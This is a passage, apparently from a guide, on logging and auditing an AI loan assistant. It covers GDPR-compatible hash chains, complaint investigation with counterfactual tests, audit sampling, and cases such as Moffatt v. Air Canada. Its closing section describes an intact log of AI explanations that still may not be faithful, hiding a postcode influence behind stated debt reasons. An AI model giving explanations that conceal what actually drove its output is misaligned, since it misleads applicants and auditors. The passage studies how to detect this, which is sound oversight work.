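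A checkpoint shows that a statement was written by a certain date. If the explanation in entry 88213 matches the root from 3 March, the lender cannot have written it in August in response to the complaint. The explanation may still give the wrong reason for the assistant's recommendation to refuse.

### The conflict with data protection law

The entry contains the applicant's salary and debts, and perhaps the model's inferences about their health. The GDPR requires organizations to hold only the personal data they need, to delete it when that need and any statutory retention period have ended, and in some cases to erase it on request. But in a simple hash chain, a legally required deletion looks the same as tampering.

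The closest official guidance is about blockchains, which are hash-linked databases that several parties maintain together. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* in July 2026. The guidelines partly exclude chains run by and for a single organization, but the EDPB notes that the protective measures could be useful for any blockchain that handles personal data. The lender's log resembles such a chain, so the guidelines are a reasonable indication of what regulators would expect.

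Under the guidelines, an organization may not justify keeping data by arguing that its technology makes deletion impossible, or assume that it may keep data for as long as the chain exists. If it cannot delete the data or make it anonymous at the end of the retention period, it should not put the data on the chain.

Removing unneeded data works best before the assistant runs. If the lender removes pharmacy purchases from the bank statements before giving the statements to the assistant, the purchases won't reach the model or the log. Removing them only from the log would leave an investigator with an incomplete record of the input. A smaller log also reduces legal exposure. Office 365 for IT Pros reports a law firm's warning that records of the files Copilot opened could lead an opponent in a lawsuit to demand those files.

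### Access controls, separate storage and key deletion

*Access controls* decide who can read what. Loan officers might see entries for their own cases, auditors might see the cases under review, and only two or three people might see the model's reasoning text. Ojewale and colleagues suggest also logging each export of evidence, which records who inspected what. Their library does not protect confidentiality, so an organization that logs sensitive data with it has to add access controls and encryption.

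With *separate storage*, the personal content goes into an ordinary database, and the chain or tree holds only its fingerprint. The lender can later delete the content, and the remaining fingerprints will still match each other. But a plain fingerprint can reveal a short text. If the log contained the fingerprint of "monthly income €4,000", anyone could compute fingerprints for every whole amount up to €20,000 in a fraction of a second and find the match. The lender therefore adds a long random number, called a *salt*, and stores it with the content:

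fingerprint = H( salt, content )

Someone who guesses an applicant's income can't check the guess against the fingerprint without the salt. The salt also protects other applicants, because an inclusion proof contains the fingerprint of a neighboring entry. When the retention period ends, the lender deletes the salt along with the content.

With *key deletion*, the lender encrypts each applicant's content under a separate key, which it keeps in another system. Destroying the key makes every copy of that content unreadable, including copies in old backups that would be hard to find and edit. The encrypted text stays in place, so its fingerprint still matches and the chain remains intact. Each applicant needs a separate key because destroying a shared key would erase every applicant's content.

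Each of these measures has a cost:

| Measure | What the lender gives up |
|---|---|
| Access controls | Investigations take longer. Nothing is erased, and administrators may still be able to read everything |
| Separate storage with salted fingerprints | The lender has to keep two systems in step. After deletion, it can prove only that some entry existed at a certain time |
| Key deletion | Losing a key by accident destroys evidence. Erasure depends on destroying every copy of the key and on the encryption remaining unbroken |

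### What regulators have said about hashes and encryption

According to the EDPB, personal data that has been encrypted or hashed, even with a salt, is still personal data under the GDPR. If the organization deletes the key, the encrypted data should become unintelligible, unless someone has already copied the key or later breaks the encryption. The EDPB warns that even perfect encryption will eventually be broken if a blockchain lasts indefinitely. Deleting the salt should likewise make it impossible to link a salted hash to a person, provided that the salt was random and never leaked. Hashes without a salt or key are generally not enough to protect personal data on a public blockchain.

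The EDPB is most favorable to *cryptographic commitments*, which let someone prove later that they held a certain text. The strongest type reveals nothing about the text, so it becomes useless once the organization deletes the text and the secret value needed to check the commitment.

The guidelines are not entirely consistent about hashes. One passage accepts a keyed hash on the chain as proof that data exists elsewhere, but a later one advises against recording personal data on a blockchain in clear, encrypted or hashed form. The safest course for the lender is to keep even the encrypted content off the chain and put only salted fingerprints or commitments on it. The lender can then delete the encrypted content from its main database and rely on deleting the keys for the backups.

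The checkpoints may be personal data for the lender but anonymous for the auditor who holds them. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) explain that data can be personal for one organization and anonymous for another that has no realistic means of identifying anyone. This follows the CJEU's September 2025 judgment in *EDPS v SRB*, which *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines* (Joshi, Brookes and Young, 2026) summarizes in similar terms. An independent auditor could probably learn nothing about any applicant from a root that covers thousands of salted entries. But if a company stores the checkpoints on the lender's behalf, then under the draft, whether they are personal data depends on the lender's perspective. The lender should send roots, not the fingerprints of individual entries, which are easier to connect to a person.

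### Corrections and deletions as new entries

An applicant also has a right to have wrong data corrected. The EDPB accepts that a later entry can sometimes do this by cancelling the earlier one, which stays in the chain. If the applicant proves that the car loan has ended, the lender can add an entry that corrects the monthly payments from €1,840 to €1,420. The old figure should stay for as long as the lender may need to explain the refusal, because it led to the wrong decision.

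Deletion is more open to abuse. A lender could hide a bad explanation by destroying the key and calling this data protection, and the chain would still verify. To make that harder, the lender can require two people to approve each deletion and block deletions while a complaint is open. It should also log each deletion with the entry number, date, reason and approvers' staff numbers, but none of the deleted content.

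## Use the log to investigate a complaint or audit the system

In August, the refused applicant complains to the lender that the March letter counted a €420 car payment on a loan that had already ended. The applicant also suspects the lender of turning down people from their part of town. The lender still has the log entry, and an outside party can confirm that nobody has changed it. But the entry will help the applicant only if somebody can make the lender answer questions about it.

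### Who has to answer to whom

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens defined accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, an auditor, a parliament or a journalist. Bovens argues that without possible consequences, the actor is only providing information. The consequences need not be formal. For example, many ombudsmen cannot impose penalties but are still good at obtaining redress.

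By this definition, a lender that keeps excellent records is not yet accountable, because there may be no forum that ever examines them. A forum can use the log as evidence when it questions the lender. In the loan case, the first forum is the lender's complaints department, and an ombudsman, a regulator or a court may follow.

Diakopoulos (2026) similarly argues in *Auditing AI Behavior* that audits produce information that a forum must then understand and use. The value of an internal audit depends on the power and independence of the unit that does it. If a product team examines its own product, Diakopoulos thinks "evaluation" or "assurance" may be a better word. The lender therefore should not give the complaint to officer 226, who refused the loan, or to the team that runs the assistant.

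### Reviewing the process behind a decision

In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) draw on English administrative law, under which courts review public bodies' decisions, generally asking whether the process was lawful rather than whether the outcome was right. A decision-maker must consider all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant, must not rely on false information, and may take advice but not hand the whole decision to someone else. Cobbe and colleagues borrow the idea of examining a process step by step, from the purchase of a system to the investigation of its results, but do not want to impose these legal standards on private companies. They call a system *reviewable* if its records make this examination possible.

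The records have to show what happened, because daily practice often differs from the written procedure. Incomplete records can also mislead an investigator. If the lender's log contained only the officer's 41 seconds, the investigator would blame the officer and might never learn that the assistant had miscounted the debts.

### Investigating the loan complaint

The investigator looks up application 40517 and finds entry 88213, the entry for the refusal letter, and the approval and waiver that allowed the assistant to go live. The first job is to block any scheduled deletion of these records.

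The investigator then runs the integrity check, using the fingerprint on the applicant's receipt and an inclusion proof. The investigator should also ask for the applicant's copy of the letter. If it differs from the logged text, the lender logged one letter and sent another, which no proof about the log could have revealed.

The investigator then compares the explanation with its sources as they stood on 3 March. The investigator has to judge the decision under version 12 of the policy, even if the lender has since raised its cap. The figures in the explanation all match the archived policy and bank statements, but line 11 marks the car payment as the final instalment. Without that payment, the applicant was under the cap, so the refusal was wrong.

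To find out what drove the recommendation, the investigator runs a small counterfactual test, giving version 7 of the model the stored input with one change at a time. The results might look like this:

| Version of the file | Refusals in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 20 |
| Postcode changed | 20 |
| Car payment removed | 0 |
| Line 11 reworded as "loan fully repaid, no further payments" | 1 |

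The refusal recurred every time, so it was not due to chance. It depended on the debt, as the explanation stated, and changing the postcode made no difference. The last row suggests that the assistant can allow for a loan that has ended, but only if this is explicit in the statement.

The investigator needs the postcode test on 1,000 applicants that the waiver required, because one file cannot settle the complaint about discrimination. If the lender never finished the test, the investigator should report that too.

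### Deciding where the error lay

An error can enter at several points, and each needs a different repair:

| Place | What the records would show | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A source was false or out of date | No error; the bank statements were right |
| Retrieval | A relevant passage never reached the model | No error; line 11 was in the input |
| Model | The model had the right input but drew the wrong conclusion | The assistant counted a loan that had ended |
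| Wording | The text hid or distorted something the lender knew | The officer's screen was clear, but the letter listed the car loan without mentioning the final instalment |
| Human review | A person had the evidence and did not act on it | The officer refused without asking about the car |

The assistant made the first mistake, the lender's own check caught it, and officer 226 let it through anyway. The officer had a long queue, and the lending software accepted a refusal while the question about the car was still open. Changing the software to require an answer would probably prevent more errors than sending the officer on a training course.

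The lender can also search the log for other refusals in which the check found contrary evidence and the officer did nothing about it. The lender can then reopen those cases, even if the applicants never complained.

A different officer should decide the application again. The reply to the applicant should state that the assistant counted a loan that had ended and that the officer did not act on a warning. A letter that only repeated the 46% would leave out most of what happened, and the CJEU requires an account of the procedure "actually applied" when a decision is automated. If the applicant has taken a more expensive loan elsewhere, they may also ask the lender to pay the difference in cost.

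### If the model has been retired

If the provider had retired version 7 in July, the investigator would lose only the reruns. They could still use the records to verify the entry, compare the explanation with the sources, and establish what the officer saw and did. Running the file on version 8 would show how version 8 treats it, which is useful for the next applicant but weak evidence about what happened in March.

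The remaining substitutes are the tests that the lender logged while version 7 was in use and a comparison of real applicants in the log. Suppose version 7 recommended refusing 12 of 80 (15%) applicants from this postcode whose debts were under the cap, but only 40 of 1,000 (4%) such applicants from elsewhere. A gap this large would very rarely arise by chance. However, the two groups may differ in other ways, such as missed payments, so the gap justifies further investigation but doesn't prove that the postcode mattered.

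When the provider announces a retirement date for the model, the lender can take every file with an open complaint, plus a random sample of the others, rerun them with the postcodes changed, and log the results. A lender that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep a copy of the model.

### A periodic audit of 300 explanations

A complaint leads the investigator to one case. To learn how often explanations go wrong, an auditor needs a random sample. Suppose the auditor draws 300 of the year's 100,000 explanations and finds an unsupported claim in 12 of them. The rate in the sample is 4%, but another sample would give a slightly different figure. With *p* for the observed rate, *n* for the sample size and *z* = 1.96, a standard formula (the Wilson interval) gives a 95% range for the true rate:

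( p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) ÷ ( 1 + z²/n )

For 12 out of 300, the range is about 2.3% to 6.9%, so the lender sent between about 2,300 and 6,900 explanations with an unsupported claim that year. If its target was 3%, the lender cannot tell from this audit whether it met the target.

An audit that finds no errors in 300 random explanations is still compatible with an error rate of about 1%, or 1,000 faulty explanations a year. If the true rate is *r*, the chance that the sample contains no errors is (1 − r)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *r* is 1%.

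The uncertainty is greater for smaller groups. If a fifth of the recommendations are refusals, the sample will contain about 60 of them, and finding no errors in 60 refusals rules out only error rates above about 5%. Since errors in refusals do the most harm to applicants, the auditor should sample refusals separately.

The auditor should draw the sample from the lending system's list of decisions, because a sample drawn from the log would leave out any decision the log missed. Diakopoulos adds that a strong audit is clear about its thresholds and the limits of its sample, which leaves the audited organization less room to dispute the result. In this audit, the auditor has to decide before starting whether a partly supported claim counts as an error.

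The lender's staff should not know in advance which entries the auditor will pick. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Of these, 87% reported that their organization recorded information about its system automatically, 16% said it had found problems in its records, and 23% said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One respondent described colleagues making "mass changes" to data to meet their performance targets, then changing it back after the audit. This is one anecdote, but the lender can guard against the practice with little effort by having the auditor choose the sample after receiving a checkpoint.

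### Why complaints and searches make poor samples

If the lender audits only the complaints it has received, it can misjudge the error rate. Suppose 4,000 of the 100,000 explanations (4%) contain an unsupported claim, and that 5% of the people who receive one complain, compared with 0.5% of everyone else. The lender then receives 200 complaints about faulty explanations and 480 about sound ones. An auditor who read only the complaints would find a fault in 29% of them, while a manager who divided the 200 justified complaints by 100,000 would report an error rate of 0.2%.

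Complaints also miss some kinds of error almost entirely. Applicants who get their loan rarely complain about the reasons, and a refused applicant cannot see from the letter that a postcode mattered. The number of complaints may even fall because the letters have become more persuasive. Complaints still help the auditor discover new kinds of error, such as the ended car loan, and then look for them in the random sample.

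A similar problem arises when the organization under investigation does the search itself. In a US copyright case against OpenAI, The New York Times and other publishers wanted a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI proposed instead to search for the conversations that involved the publishers. According to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, a magistrate judge rejected that proposal, and a district judge upheld the decision in January 2026. With only OpenAI's search results, the publishers could not have checked what the search had missed or worked out how common such conversations were.

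The judges also had to consider the users' privacy. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the three safeguards that satisfied them: reducing the number of logs from tens of billions to 20 million, removing identifying details, and restricting by court order how the parties could use the material. A lender could give an outside auditor loan files on similar terms.

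Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs. They dated from before the company introduced a filter against reproducing protected text, and later logs could not have shown how ChatGPT behaved without it. In July the publishers asked the court to penalize OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* describes their allegations that OpenAI deleted conversation logs and concealed for two years that it had tools to search for the publishers' content.

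### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the customer had kept the crucial record. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to a page that said the policy did not cover requests made after the trip. The link was in effect a citation to a source that contradicted the claim, and a support check should catch that kind of error.

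Moffatt bought two tickets, applied for the refund within a week and later sent Air Canada a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still did not pay. The airline argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

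Air Canada also lost arguments because it did not produce records. It relied on the terms of its tariff but never supplied them, so the tribunal found that defence unproven. It gave no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so the tribunal drew an *adverse inference* (it assumed the missing evidence would not have helped the airline) and accepted Moffatt's figure of about $380 per flight. A lender that could not produce the explanation it showed an applicant might face a similar inference.

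The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including $650.88 in damages. Based on the decision's own figures, the damages should have been $670.88. The two tickets cost $794.98 and $845.38, for a total of $1,640.36, but the decision gives $1,630.36. It also overstates the reduced price of the first flight by $10. Anyone can find these errors because the tribunal printed every amount it used, which is a good reason to do the same in a loan refusal.

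The case is well known but narrow. According to National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, the chatbot predated generative AI, and the tribunal heard no evidence about how it worked. The tribunal did not need that evidence because the claim concerned what the chatbot told Moffatt, which the screenshot showed. But a screenshot of a refusal letter would not show why a lender's AI assistant recommended refusal. The decision also does not settle whether an AI developer owes anything to its customers' customers.

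### Evidence held by other people and companies

Moffatt was fortunate to have a copy. The plaintiffs in a 2025 trial over a fatal Florida crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, had to recover the crash data themselves. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla said it did not have the data. After a hacker working for the plaintiffs extracted it from a chip in the car, Tesla told the court that the data had been on its own servers all along.

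The jury found the driver mostly to blame but Tesla also responsible, and awarded $242 million, including punitive damages. It is unclear how much the missing data influenced the jury. Tesla contested the verdict and called the evidence about the data "highly prejudicial but irrelevant" (Fortune, 2025). Two experts interviewed for Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) pointed instead to Autopilot's use on unsuitable roads and its weak monitoring of drivers.

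Often no single company has all the evidence. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Jankov and Piernot, 2026), an analysis published by an association of privacy professionals, argues that the organization with the legal duty to explain a decision often lacks the records it needs. Companies that connect their software to an AI service often log what goes in and out, but not the model version, prompt, retrieved documents or later processing behind each result. If the lender bought its assistant from a software company, that company may hold the search settings, while the model's provider knows what it changed in the model and when.

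Even a log of the "complete" input may have a gap. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each company in the chain can add its own standing instructions to a model, often without the others knowing. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that a risk may arise only from the way different companies' technologies interact. For example, the software company might shorten bank entries to save space, which removes the words "final instalment". The model would then treat the last payment on a car loan like any other, even though both products were working as intended.

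The lender has the most power to fix this before it signs a contract. Cobbe and colleagues advise buyers to secure ways to audit suppliers or compel them to provide information. For the loan assistant, that means a version number with every answer, notice of changes, and access to the old version for a time after the provider retires it. A large provider may refuse to negotiate with a small lender.

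### Trade secrets and access for outsiders

Suppliers may also refuse to disclose what they know. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian who asked how an automated system had calculated rent subsidies. The person did not get the information because a third party owned the system and intellectual property rights protected it. A company can also obstruct a request by sending too much information. If the lender sent the loan applicant 900 pages of server records, the applicant would struggle to find the one line about the car loan.

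To test the assistant, an outsider must at least be able to change its inputs and observe its outputs. Diakopoulos explains that some audits also need the model's internal parameters or facts about its training, and that an auditor may need access to several companies. The applicant has only one letter about one application. They cannot find out what the assistant would have recommended with a different address, so they depend on a regulator, a court or an independent auditor to run that test.

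### An intact log of unfaithful explanations

Suppose an auditor gets full access and finds 20,000 refusals that all cite debt. Every citation supports its claim, and the whole log matches its checkpoints. The assistant may still have recommended refusing some of these applicants because of their postcodes, and the auditor could not tell from the log.

Cobbe and colleagues' proposal to examine the process instead of the reasons helps only partly. They suggest that a reviewer can often judge whether a system used irrelevant information by checking which factors its designers selected and which data went in, without understanding how the model works. This works for a scoring model with 20 chosen inputs. But a language model that reads whole bank statements receives the applicant's address, favourite shops and pharmacy bills along with the debts, and the list of inputs does not show which of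 them affected its recommendation.

The auditor therefore has to run the postcode test as well as read the log. The 300 sampled files can be reused for the test, which may reveal an influence that appears in none of the explanations and that the auditor could not have found by reading the log.
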